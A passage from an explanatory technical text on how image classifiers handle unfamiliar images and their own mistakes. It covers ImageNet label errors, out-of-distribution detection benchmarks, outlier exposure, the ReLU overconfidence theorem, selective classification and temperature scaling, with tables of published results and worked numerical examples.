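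ImageNet's own label errors provide a harder test. A recent relabelling of the 50,000 validation pictures left 2,597 without a class because the annotators were uncertain or thought that none fitted. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, had annotators examine each of these using reverse image search, a language model's description and pictures of similar classes. The annotators named an object outside the 1,000 classes in 655 of them. One shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

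Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight networks on these pictures, each with 21 methods of scoring how familiar an image is. Some methods use only the network's output, and others use its internal features. They set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the ordinary validation pictures, then counted how many unfamiliar pictures the method also accepted. The table gives the results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight networks, on these pictures and some older test sets.

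| Unfamiliar pictures | Number | Wrongly accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| NINCO | 5,879 | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | 18.0% | 0.958 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 31,802 | 18.8% | 0.962 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% | 0.842 |

NINCO covers 64 classes outside ImageNet's list. Its makers checked every picture by hand for objects from the list, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). ImageNet-OOD takes its pictures from ImageNet-21K.

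The 18.0% for ImageNet-O is much better than the 2019 figures, but the comparison is unfair for at least two reasons. EVA02-L had trained on ImageNet-21K, and Hendrycks and colleagues had warned that such training makes their test trivial. The figures in the table also come from the best of the 21 methods for each dataset, while the 2019 figures used plain confidence. Someone who installs a detector can't pick the best method this way, because they have to choose before seeing the unfamiliar pictures.

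Fi-ImageNet-1k allows a fairer comparison because every network was tested on the same pictures with the same methods. ResNet-50, a design published in 2016, accepted 80.2% of the unfamiliar pictures with the method that worked best for it. Among networks trained on ImageNet's labels, DINOv3-7B had the lowest rate. It dates from 2025 and has about 260 times as many weights as ResNet-50, but it still accepted 64.4% of the pictures.

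That is close to a worst case for ordinary photographs. ImageNet's original annotators had accepted each of these pictures as an example of a listed class, and 358 of them show a close relative of that class, such as another breed or a near-identical instrument. The iNaturalist plants, which EVA02-L almost always rejected, are at the other extreme. A single error rate for "unfamiliar images" therefore means little unless we know how similar the images are to the listed classes.

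Some of the good results on other test sets may also come from detecting where a picture was collected rather than what it shows. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, investigated this for detectors that train on examples of unfamiliar images. They fitted a linear detector to the internal features of 11 ImageNet networks. Its average AUROC was 0.989 when it had trained on other pictures from the unfamiliar dataset used for testing, but 0.917 when it had trained only on different unfamiliar datasets.

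With networks trained on CIFAR-100, the drop was from 0.945 to 0.747. A score that needed no unfamiliar examples did better, at 0.808. The detector had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets, which doesn't help with a user's photographs from elsewhere.

### Which class is likelier, and how likely the image is

Training teaches a classifier which class is most likely given the image, or p(class | image). This is different from p(image), the probability of coming across such an image in the first place. Bayes' rule connects the two:

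p(class | image) = p(image | class) × p(class) / p(image)

When we compare two classes for the same image, p(image) cancels out. Suppose dogs and cats are the only classes and are equally common. One image has probability 10⁻³ among dog pictures and 10⁻⁵ among cat pictures. A much stranger image has probabilities of 10⁻³⁰ and 10⁻³². In both cases "dog" is 100 times as likely as "cat", so the correct confidence in "dog" is about 0.99. A perfect classifier would give both images the same output, although the second is 10²⁷ times rarer. A real network has no training data for images like the second one, so training does not ensure that it gets even the ratio right.

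This explains why a few typical features can be enough. The evolved "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the search only had to produce features that set a class apart from the others, and could leave out the rest of the object. Many of their patterns repeated the same feature. Removing the extra copies usually lowered the confidence a little, which suggests that the network treated them as further evidence even though no real object has them.

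Photographs can contain such features by accident. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of difficult photographs and concluded that networks apply visual concepts too broadly, for example by labeling metal as a sundial or thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders. They studied this on pictures that did belong to one of the classes, but thought it might also explain some of the failures on ImageNet-O.

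The answer also depends on which classes are available for comparison. Vision-language models compare a picture with written names, so anyone can easily test this by adding names, without retraining. With only the 1,000 ImageNet names, the model SigLIP2-g wrongly accepted 71.8% of the pictures in Fi-ImageNet-1k. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had a language model list about 19,600 things similar to the ImageNet classes, and counted a picture as unfamiliar if it matched these names better than the ImageNet names. This reduced the rate to 51.3%.

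When the correct names of the 522 kinds of object in the test were added instead, only 6.0% of the pictures got through. Nobody could use that list in practice, since it requires knowing in advance what users will submit. But the result shows that the model's features were good enough to tell a Denison barb from an electric ray once both names were on the list.

### Confidence far from the training data

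Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 in almost every direction as the input moves away from the training data. ReLU networks are a common type, built from units that output max(t, 0) for an input t. The theorem also covers those with convolutions and many other standard components.

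Each ReLU unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on. As long as no unit switches, the score of every class k is a linear function of the pixel values x:

sₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ

A network has a finite number of on-off patterns, and each pattern applies within a region with flat sides. A straight line from the origin, where all pixel values are zero, can therefore cross only a finite number of boundaries. After the last one, it stays in the same region.

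The small function from the proof about random labels behaves this way. Beyond its last threshold, 2.5, all three units are on, so the output rises by the sum of their weights, 2 − 6 + 10 = 6, each time x increases by 1. The output is 1 at x = 3 and 43 at x = 10.

In a classifier, the gap between the scores of two classes also changes at a constant rate once the line has entered its last region. Suppose there are two classes and the gap starts at zero and grows by 0.3 per unit. At distance d, the confidence is then

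1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d))

| Distance | Gap between the scores | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.953 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.998 |

According to the theorem, for almost every input x and any confidence below 1, some multiple of x gives a class a confidence above that level. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same weights vₖ in any region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very mild condition for a normally trained network. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only moves the effect farther out. If the constant is 2, the confidence reaches 0.953 at a distance of 20 instead of 10.

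Real images never reach this limit, because pixel values have a maximum. Moving away from the origin along a straight line means multiplying all the pixel values by the same number. If the brightest pixel of a photograph is at 80% of the maximum, we can multiply by at most 1.25 before that pixel exceeds it. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to images. The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence fall with distance, but it doesn't predict how confident a network will be about an image of a pickup truck or a screen full of static.

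Some classifiers do become less confident as the input moves away from the training data. A radial basis function (RBF) network compares the input with stored training examples, and each example's contribution shrinks rapidly with distance. When the input is far from all of them, every class score is close to zero, so with ten classes, softmax gives each a probability of about 0.1. Hein and colleagues also proved this, and wrote that obtaining a similar guarantee for neural networks is a very important open problem.

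### Drifting towards a constant guess

Experiments with ordinary-sized images often show the opposite of what the ReLU theorem might suggest. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less like the training data, outputs moved towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, this guess is the class frequencies in the training set, so a CIFAR-10 network would drift towards a probability of 0.1 for each class.

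The researchers tested this on image and text datasets with several kinds of change, including noise, blur, and artistic renditions of objects such as sketches. To measure how much a test set differed from the training set, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The better this classifier did, the closer the main network's outputs were to the constant guess.

Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the later layers. In a trained network, a layer's weights respond mainly to a limited set of directions, and the features of training images largely lie along them. Features of unusual images fit these directions less well, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. Each layer also adds constants that don't depend on the input. When the signal is weak, these constants dominate the output, and Kang and colleagues found that the constants alone produce something close to the class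 frequencies.

For example, suppose the constants are all zero and a familiar photograph gets the scores (4, 1, 0), which give a confidence of 0.936. If the signal shrinks to a tenth, the scores become (0.4, 0.1, 0) and the confidence falls to 0.415, not far above the one third expected from a pure guess.

This is compatible with the ReLU theorem, which covers inputs that grow without limit in a fixed direction, so that the signal grows with them. In these experiments, the inputs stayed at an ordinary size and their content changed.

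Outputs do not always drift toward the constant guess. When the researchers altered MNIST digits deliberately to cause errors, the signal in the network became stronger instead of weaker, and the outputs moved away from the constant guess. The same happened with a network that estimates age from photographs of faces when they added scattered extreme pixel values to the photographs. The network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The noise happened to contain a feature that the network used, like the orange and blue of the evolved starfish.

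Most of the test images in this study still belonged to the training classes, so its results apply more to a pencil sketch of a cat than to an object that belongs to none of them. A photograph of a Tyrannosaurus has much in common with the triceratops pictures in the training set, and its features may well fit the directions that the network responds to. If this explanation is right, confidence should drop most reliably for images that resemble nothing in the training set, and least reliably for images that closely resemble the training classes or were found by searching for high confidence. The results on iNaturalist plants, Fi-ImageNet-1k and the evolved patterns are consistent with this.

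Even when its confidence drops, an ordinary classifier still names a class. Kang and colleagues compared it with a network that predicts the reward for each action. The reward is 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, naming the same class for every image earns an average of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best choice that ignores the image is to abstain. As the images became less like the training images, this network abstained more often, while the ordinary classifier, which was not trained with the option to abstain, almost never did.

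### Modelling the likelihood of the image

If classifiers have this problem because they ignore p(image), an obvious remedy is to train a second model to estimate p(image) and reject images with a low estimate. Bishop proposed this in 1994. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea with generative models, which learn the distribution of the training images and can produce new ones.

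They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then applied it to SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The model's score can be expressed in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to store each pixel value using the model's predictions. Fewer bits mean that the model assigns the image a higher likelihood.

| Training set | Familiar test images | Unfamiliar test images |
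|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10: 3.464 bits | SVHN: 2.389 bits |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST: 2.958 bits | MNIST (digits): 1.833 bits |

The model assigned a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar house numbers than to the familiar CIFAR-10 images. Over the 3,072 values in an image, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. Anyone who used this model to reject unlikely images would have accepted the house numbers and rejected pictures of dogs and trucks first.

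The result was not caused by a few outliers. Two other kinds of generative model also assigned higher likelihoods to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10, and so did an average of five separately trained Glow models. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout training. The method did work as intended when a model was trained on house numbers instead, since that model did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10.

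Nalisnick and colleagues explain this by the spread of the pixel values. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but those of SVHN vary less, so in their words it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. A single number in place of an image is enough to see why this matters. Suppose the training data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the model is the matching bell curve. The average log-likelihood of data with mean 0 and variance v is then

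−½ log(2π) − v/2

Under a standard normal model, the average log-likelihood is −1.42 for the training data, which have mean 0 and variance v = 1. It rises to −1.04 for other data with mean 0 and v = 0.25, and to −0.92 for data that are always exactly 0, although such data look nothing like the training set.

Glow behaved the same way. Among the images tested on the CIFAR-10 model, those of a single uniform colour scored best, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Reducing the contrast of CIFAR-10 pictures by moving their pixel values towards mid-grey also raised the likelihood the model gave them. For a simplified version of Glow, the researchers derived an approximate formula that predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever weights the model has learned.

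The likelihood these models assign to an image thus depends heavily on how smooth and uniform the image is, and a plain grey square is very smooth. The likelihood is therefore little help in judging whether the image shows one of the ten classes. Nalisnick and colleagues do not rule out using generative models to detect unfamiliar images, and they cite work in which other scores or changes to the training made the models better at it.

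## What changes when unrelated images are put into the training set?

Unrelated pictures can get into a training set by accident, or developers can add them on purpose. What the network learns from them depends on their training target. Pictures that get in by accident when a dataset is collected from the web usually have one of the existing class labels. Developers who add unrelated pictures on purpose can give them a separate class, or train the network to divide its probability evenly among the existing classes.

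### Unrelated pictures with a class label

*Deep Learning Classification With Noisy Labels* (2020) gives the example of a chair labelled "chihuahua" in a dataset of dog breeds. Researchers call this open-set label noise, meaning that none of the dataset's labels is right for the image. In closed-set noise, which includes the earlier examples of dogs labelled as cats, one of the labels is right. *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) classifies open-set noise as out-of-distribution data, so these are the same kind of unfamiliar images as in the previous section, but they have labels and are in the training set.

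Image collections from the web tend to contain both kinds of error. The benchmark in *EvidentialMix* (2020) therefore sets both the noise rate and the closed-set share, which is the fraction of wrongly labeled pictures that belong to another class on the list. At a noise rate of 40% and a closed-set share of 25%, 10% of all pictures belong to another class on the list and 30% belong to none.

*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) questioned the common assumption that open-set noise is as harmful as closed-set noise. The researchers replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures from CIFAR-100, which has none of the same classes. A network trained on this mixture reached a test accuracy of 88.5%. A network trained with 20% uniform label noise instead reached 86.9%, although its training set had 40,000 correctly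 labelled pictures, compared with 30,000 in the mixture.

A likely reason is that a cat labelled "dog" contradicts the correctly labelled cats, and the test set contains more cats. An apple labelled "dog" contradicts no correct label. The network may have learned to classify some apples as dogs, but the test accuracy does not measure that because the test set contains no apples.

The labels in this experiment had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real open-set pictures may resemble the class they are labelled as, which could change the results. The aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray" is an example. If a search engine returned hundreds of pictures of these fish under that label, the network could learn to classify such fish as electric rays.

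### Adding pictures with random labels

Wei and colleagues also added unrelated pictures with random class labels to the full CIFAR-10 training set. The pictures came from a set of 300,000 web images in the *outlier exposure* code repository by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, who had removed the CIFAR classes. When the CIFAR-10 labels were correct, the extra pictures did less harm as their number increased. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, adding many extra pictures raised test accuracy above that of ordinary training. Extra pictures that did show CIFAR-10 classes but had random labels lowered accuracy in both cases.

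One proposed explanation is that the network has a limited capacity to memorise, and the unrelated images use up some of it. The measured losses are consistent with this, since the network fitted the wrong CIFAR-10 labels more slowly when there were more unrelated images.

A network can eventually memorise fixed random labels, so the researchers next gave each extra picture a new random label every time they used the picture. The table shows the effect on CIFAR-10 test accuracy.

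| Errors in the CIFAR-10 training set | Ordinary training | With extra pictures and changing labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform noise | 86.9% | 91.1% |
| 50% uniform noise | 69.5% | 82.5% |
| 40% noise in five classes, towards a similar class | 78.3% | 90.0% |
| 40% image-dependent noise | 68.4% | 85.4% |
| 40% of pictures replaced from CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 91.5% |

On Clothing1M, the dataset of shop pictures with real label errors, the technique raised accuracy at the end of training from 68.2% to 72.4%. Adding it to DivideMix raised accuracy from 73.8% to 74.4%.

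*Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (2022) similarly suggests that unrelated pictures might act as regularisation, but does not test this separately. In its experiments with open-set noise, a method that chooses its own validation pictures beat a rival by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, even though up to 40% of the chosen pictures had bad labels. With closed-set noise, results were worse when the validation set had more bad labels.

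### A class for fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried to protect their networks by giving fooling images their own class. They evolved images to fool a trained network, added them to the training set under that class's label, and trained a new network. Then they evolved images against the new network to see whether it was harder to fool.

On MNIST, the first round of retraining added 6,000 fooling images to the training set, as many as there are pictures of a typical digit, and each later round added 1,000 more. This produced fifteen networks, including the original. The median confidence for new fooling images fell to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but stayed above 97% for all the others. It was 99.15% for the fifteenth, even though fooling images made up about a quarter of that network's training set. The error rate on real digits stayed close to 1% throughout.

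The method seemed to work much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 patterns as a 1,001st class, about seven times as many as an ordinary class has. After retraining, the network's median confidence in new fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, and its error rate on ordinary ImageNet pictures stayed at 42.6%. Retraining did not prevent fooling when there were fewer patterns.

They then tested the retrained network on 70 recognisable pictures from the website where people breed images with the same kind of pattern generator. The network put 45 of them in the fooling class, so it had learned the look of the generator's images, whether or not they showed a recognisable object. This would also explain why retraining failed on MNIST, since the patterns are harder to tell from digits than from photographs. The second search on ImageNet used the same generator, so the drop to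 11.7% does not show how the network would respond to static or to a photograph of something outside the list.

### Equal probability for every class

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used a large and varied collection of real pictures and kept the original classes. They trained the network to give every class the same probability on an unrelated picture. If x is a picture from the training classes, x′ is an unrelated picture and K is the number of classes, the loss is

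−log p(labelled class | x) − λ · (1/K) Σ_c log p(c | x′)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is lowest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. For images, the researchers set λ to 0.5 so that classification accuracy hardly changed.

The slope of the sum in the second term with respect to the score of class i is pᵢ − 1/K. Suppose the classifier gives an unrelated picture scores of 4 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, so its confidence in "cat" is 0.936. The slopes are then 0.603, −0.287 and −0.316. Subtracting them from the scores, which is a step of size 1 leaving out λ, lowers the confidence to 0.857, and further steps move it towards one third.

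Random labels that change constantly have the same average effect as an even target, because each class is the label equally often. Wei and colleagues proved this but found that only the random labels protect against wrong labels in the training set. With 40% uniform label noise on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 77.9% with ordinary training, 78.1% with outlier exposure, which uses an even target, and 86.3% with changing random labels. The researchers attribute the difference to the random variation between training steps, which an even target lacks.

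Hendrycks and colleagues trained each network as usual, then trained it for ten more epochs with the new loss. The unrelated training pictures came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, or from ImageNet-22K. They tested the networks on other datasets, such as textures, scenes and artificial noise. The table gives the average AUROC for using the network's confidence to tell familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

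| Training classes | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The improvement sometimes carried over to images very different from the unrelated ones used in training. The house-number network's unrelated training images were photographs, but it also became better at rejecting emojis.

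Variety in the unrelated pictures mattered more than their number. When the outliers for a CIFAR-10 network came from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the average AUPR was 78.5%. It rose to 85.1% with 30 classes, and by only another 0.2 points with 50. With 80 Million Tiny Images, a sample of 50,000 pictures worked almost as well as the larger set. But using all of CIFAR-10 as outliers for a CIFAR-100 network hardly helped, perhaps because ten classes offer too little variety.

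Artificial outliers worked less well than real pictures. When the researchers added noise to training pictures and used those as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. Using images from a generator trained to produce examples near the boundaries between classes raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896. Training the same classifier further with real pictures as outliers raised it to 0.972.

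The same idea partly fixes models that estimate the likelihood of an image. PixelCNN++, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10, also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than familiar pictures, with an AUROC of 0.158. Training it to give unrelated pictures a lower likelihood raised the AUROC to 0.758. On CIFAR-100 pictures, the AUROC rose only from 0.524 to 0.685.

### Training on noise and on the worst noise nearby

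Hein and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a collection of unrelated photographs, so they used noise. Half of their noise images were training pictures with shuffled pixels, and the other half had random pixel values. They blurred all of them and restored the contrast. Half of every training batch was noise, and the loss on a noise image z was the logarithm of the network's confidence:

log max_c p(c | z)

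This is also lowest when all the classes have equal probability. A second version starts from each noise image and searches for a similar one on which the network is more confident. The search can change each pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then lowers the network's confidence on the most confidently classified image the search finds, so learning only the exact noise images it is shown is not enough.

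The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their classification error was between 8.4% and 8.9% in all three cases.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | Worst noise nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| Noise of the kind used in training | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
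| Photographs of classrooms | 0.738 | 0.735 | 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Both versions worked perfectly on the noise they had trained on, but only the second still worked when the experimenters altered the noise to raise the network's confidence. The networks also got better at rejecting house numbers, but not classrooms or CIFAR-100 pictures. CIFAR-100 includes pickup trucks, the earlier example of something a CIFAR-10 network should reject. These networks seem to have learned little about ordinary photographs of other things from training on noise.

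Training on the worst noise did not remove the high confidence far from the training data either. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the CIFAR-10 network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 after ordinary training and 45.3 after training on the worst noise. They then cut the pixel values back to the valid range. The ordinary network still had more than 95% confidence on 99.9% of these images, compared with 3.4% for the network trained on the worst noise. So the training helped within the valid pixel range, but less for the SVHN network, which still had more than 95% confidence on 50.2% of the images.

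### Guaranteed low confidence far away

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtain a guarantee by changing how the network calculates the score of an extra class. An ordinary class score is a weighted sum of the network's last internal features. Their method, PreLoad, squares the features for the extra class and allows only positive weights:

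extra score = Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ² + b, with every wⱼ > 0

As features grow, a score based on their squares eventually exceeds any weighted sum of them. Suppose there is one feature, g, and an ordinary class scores 2g while the extra class scores 0.01g². At g = 10, the ordinary class scores 20 and the extra class scores 1. The scores are equal at g = 200, and at g = 1,000 the extra class scores 10,000 and the ordinary class 2,000.

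Rashid and colleagues prove that if we multiply almost any input to a ReLU network by a large enough number, the extra class gets the highest probability. The result requires a mild condition similar to the one in Hein and colleagues' theorem. The proof does not establish how large the number must be, and pixel values have a maximum, so the guarantee may not apply to any valid image.

The researchers trained the extra class on the same 300,000 web pictures that Wei and colleagues used. They set each method to accept 95% of familiar pictures and measured how many unfamiliar ones it also accepted. The first two results columns show averages over six test sets, two of which are noise. The last column is for random noise multiplied by 10,000, which puts it far outside the range of real images.

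| Method | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network | CIFAR-10 network, multiplied noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 77.2% | 100% |
| Density model fitted to the features | 38.0% | 66.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary extra class | 5.7% | 27.5% | 20% |
| PreLoad | 6.0% | 25.9% | 0% |

The ordinary extra class has no guarantee, but it did about as well as PreLoad on the six test sets. PreLoad's good results on those sets must therefore come mainly from the web pictures. Squaring the features fixes the results on multiplied noise, shown in the last column. The density model also rejected all the multiplied noise, but it accepted many of the more realistic images.

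Rashid and colleagues point out that layer normalisation, which keeps a layer's features at a fixed scale, also prevents a network's confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1, because the network's scores stay bounded. But these scores can still be far enough apart to give a confidence close to 1.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that an extra class did worse than equal probabilities, the opposite of what this table shows. The two experiments used different test sets. Hendrycks and colleagues also mostly added the outliers in a short second stage of training, whereas the networks in the table trained with them from the start. The results therefore don't show which target is better in general.

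### Learning from unlabelled mixtures

Outlier exposure needs pictures that don't belong to any of the classes. If one of the classes is dogs, a random collection of web pictures will contain some, and developers who use it unsorted train the network to be unsure about dogs. Sorting the pictures by hand is expensive. In *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) have the network sort them while it trains.

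Their method uses log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), the negative of the energy. Unlike the softmax probabilities, this value changes when all the class scores fall by the same amount. In the earlier example, it is 4.07 for the scores (4, 1, 0) and −5.93 for (−6, −9, −10).

The network first trains on the labelled pictures for 30 epochs. The method then compares each unlabelled picture's score with those of the labelled ones. For CIFAR-10, a picture that scores higher than 90% of the labelled pictures joins the training set under its predicted class. One that scores lower than 70% of them is treated as an outlier, and the network is trained to give it equal probabilities for all classes. The method leaves out the rest for now and repeats the sorting every epoch. At the end, a second round of training uses the final selection.

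The cut-off makes it easy for an image to count as an outlier. If unlabelled dogs scored like labelled ones at the end of the first 30 epochs, three in ten would count as outliers. This share may change as the scores change during training.

Peng and colleagues used Tiny ImageNet as the unlabelled mixture. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar test pictures, a CIFAR-10 network trained on this mixture with plain outlier exposure also accepted 50.5% of unfamiliar ones, slightly worse than the 46.0% for a network that had not used the mixture. The new method reduced this rate to 13.1%, or to 20.5% if every unlabelled picture had to go into one of the two groups. For CIFAR-100, the new method reduced it from 80.1% with plain outlier exposure to 60.4%.

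These experimental results come with no guarantee and depend on the cut-offs. Some other settings for CIFAR-10 let through more than 80% of the unfamiliar pictures. The comparison of cut-offs uses the same benchmark as the main result, which may make the chosen setting look better than it would on new data. Tiny ImageNet supplied the unlabelled training pictures and was also one of the six test datasets, so part of the test resembled the training mixture more closely than a user's photographs might.

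## Does a classifier's confidence give away its own mistakes?

A classifier also makes mistakes on pictures that do belong to its classes, and its confidence could help a user with these in two ways. If the confidence is calibrated, the user knows how many mistakes to expect. If wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones, the user can reject the least confident answers and be left with fewer mistakes. A classifier can do well at either and badly at the other.

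### Refusing the least confident answers

In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and a person or another program handles the rest. Suppose a classifier labels six pictures and gets two wrong. The table shows what happens as the user lowers the threshold to accept one more answer at a time.

| Answers accepted | Confidence of the newest one | Right or wrong | Error rate among accepted answers |
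|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | Wrong | 50% |
| 3 | 0.95 | Right | 33% |
| 4 | 0.80 | Right | 25% |
| 5 | 0.60 | Wrong | 40% |
| 6 | 0.55 | Right | 33% |

Without a threshold, two of the six answers are wrong. Refusing the three least confident answers removes one wrong answer and two right ones, so one in three of the remaining answers is still wrong. The right answer has the higher confidence in four of the eight possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

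The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers (the risk) against the share of answers accepted (the coverage). The area under this curve, or AURC, is the average error rate over all thresholds, so lower is better. For these six answers it is 0.30. Ranking both mistakes last would give the lowest possible AURC, 0.09. The difference, 0.21, is the excess AURC, the part of the area due to bad ranking.

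This classifier is also overconfident. Its average confidence is 0.81, but only 67% of its answers are right. We could lower all six confidence values until their average matches the 67% accuracy, but the error rates in the table would not change as long as the values stayed in the same order. The wrong answer at 0.97 would get a lower value but still rank second, so the user would have to reject every answer but the top one to reject it.

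### Confidence on ordinary test pictures

Real classifiers rank their answers much better than this. Hendrycks and Gimpel split three classifiers' test answers into right and wrong and compared the confidences of the two groups.

| Dataset | Wrong answers | Average confidence of wrong answers | AUROC | AUPR for finding errors | AUPR of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.7% | 86% | 0.97 | 48% | 1.7% |
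| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 80% | 0.93 | 43% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 66% | 0.87 | 62% | 21% |

On CIFAR-10, when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had higher confidence 93% of the time. Yet the wrong answers had an average confidence of 80%, so someone who read confidence as the chance of being right would trust them far too much. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore concluded that confidence is misleading on its own but useful for comparing answers.

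The AUPR measures how useful the ranking is in practice. Here it is roughly the average share of flagged answers that are wrong. For CIFAR-10 it was more than eight times as high as with random flagging, but more than half of the flagged answers were still right because mistakes are so rare on this dataset.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues measured the gap between confidence and accuracy, called the expected calibration error, on CIFAR-100. It was 4.9% for an old five-layer LeNet and 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. In their experiments, calibration got worse as networks became deeper and wider, and also with less weight decay, though they did not claim that these changes were the cause.

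Training keeps raising a network's confidence after the network has fitted its training labels, which is one likely cause of overconfidence. Late in one run on CIFAR-100, the loss on test pictures got worse even as the test error fell from 29% to 27%, because the network was getting worse at estimating its chance of being right.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

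confidence = max_c softmax(s / T)_c

After training, the developers choose the temperature T that minimises the loss on held-out validation pictures, without changing the network's weights. For example, with scores of (4, 1, 0), a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.936 to 0.736.

This single number reduced the calibration error of the ResNet on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. The error fell from 4.6% to 0.8% for a similar network on CIFAR-10, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet. A more flexible correction, which recombined the scores of all the classes, raised the error on CIFAR-100 to 25.5% because it had so many adjustable numbers that it overfitted the validation pictures. The networks were apparently overconfident in much the same way everywhere, so one number was enough to correct them.

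Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest score, so the classifier makes the same mistakes. With two classes, it also keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, but with three or more, that order can change a little. At a temperature of 1, the scores (6, 0, 0) and (5, 0, −20) give confidences of 0.995 and 0.993, but at a temperature of 2 they give 0.909 and 0.924. Such swaps may improve or worsen the ranking. Since the temperature is the same for every picture, it can't lower the confidence of one particular mistake alone.

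### Newer networks and changed pictures

Not all neural networks show the overconfidence found in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* reported in 2021 that the newest networks, especially those without convolutions, were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less when the pictures changed. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that some still newer networks are underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was more accurate on ImageNet than an older vision transformer (86.2% compared with 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 compared with 0.038). Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's calibration error to 0.016.

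Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which contains copies of the ImageNet validation pictures with added fog, blur, compression and other damage at five levels of severity. As the damage increased, calibration error rose in the older networks, as earlier studies had found, but fell in the newer ones, even though the newer ones also made more mistakes.

The researchers explain this as two errors that partly cancel. Damage to a picture usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a network averages 80% confidence on ordinary pictures but is right 88% of the time. On blurred pictures, its confidence might average 72% and its accuracy 73%. The gap shrinks from 8 points to 1, but only because the network was underconfident to begin with.

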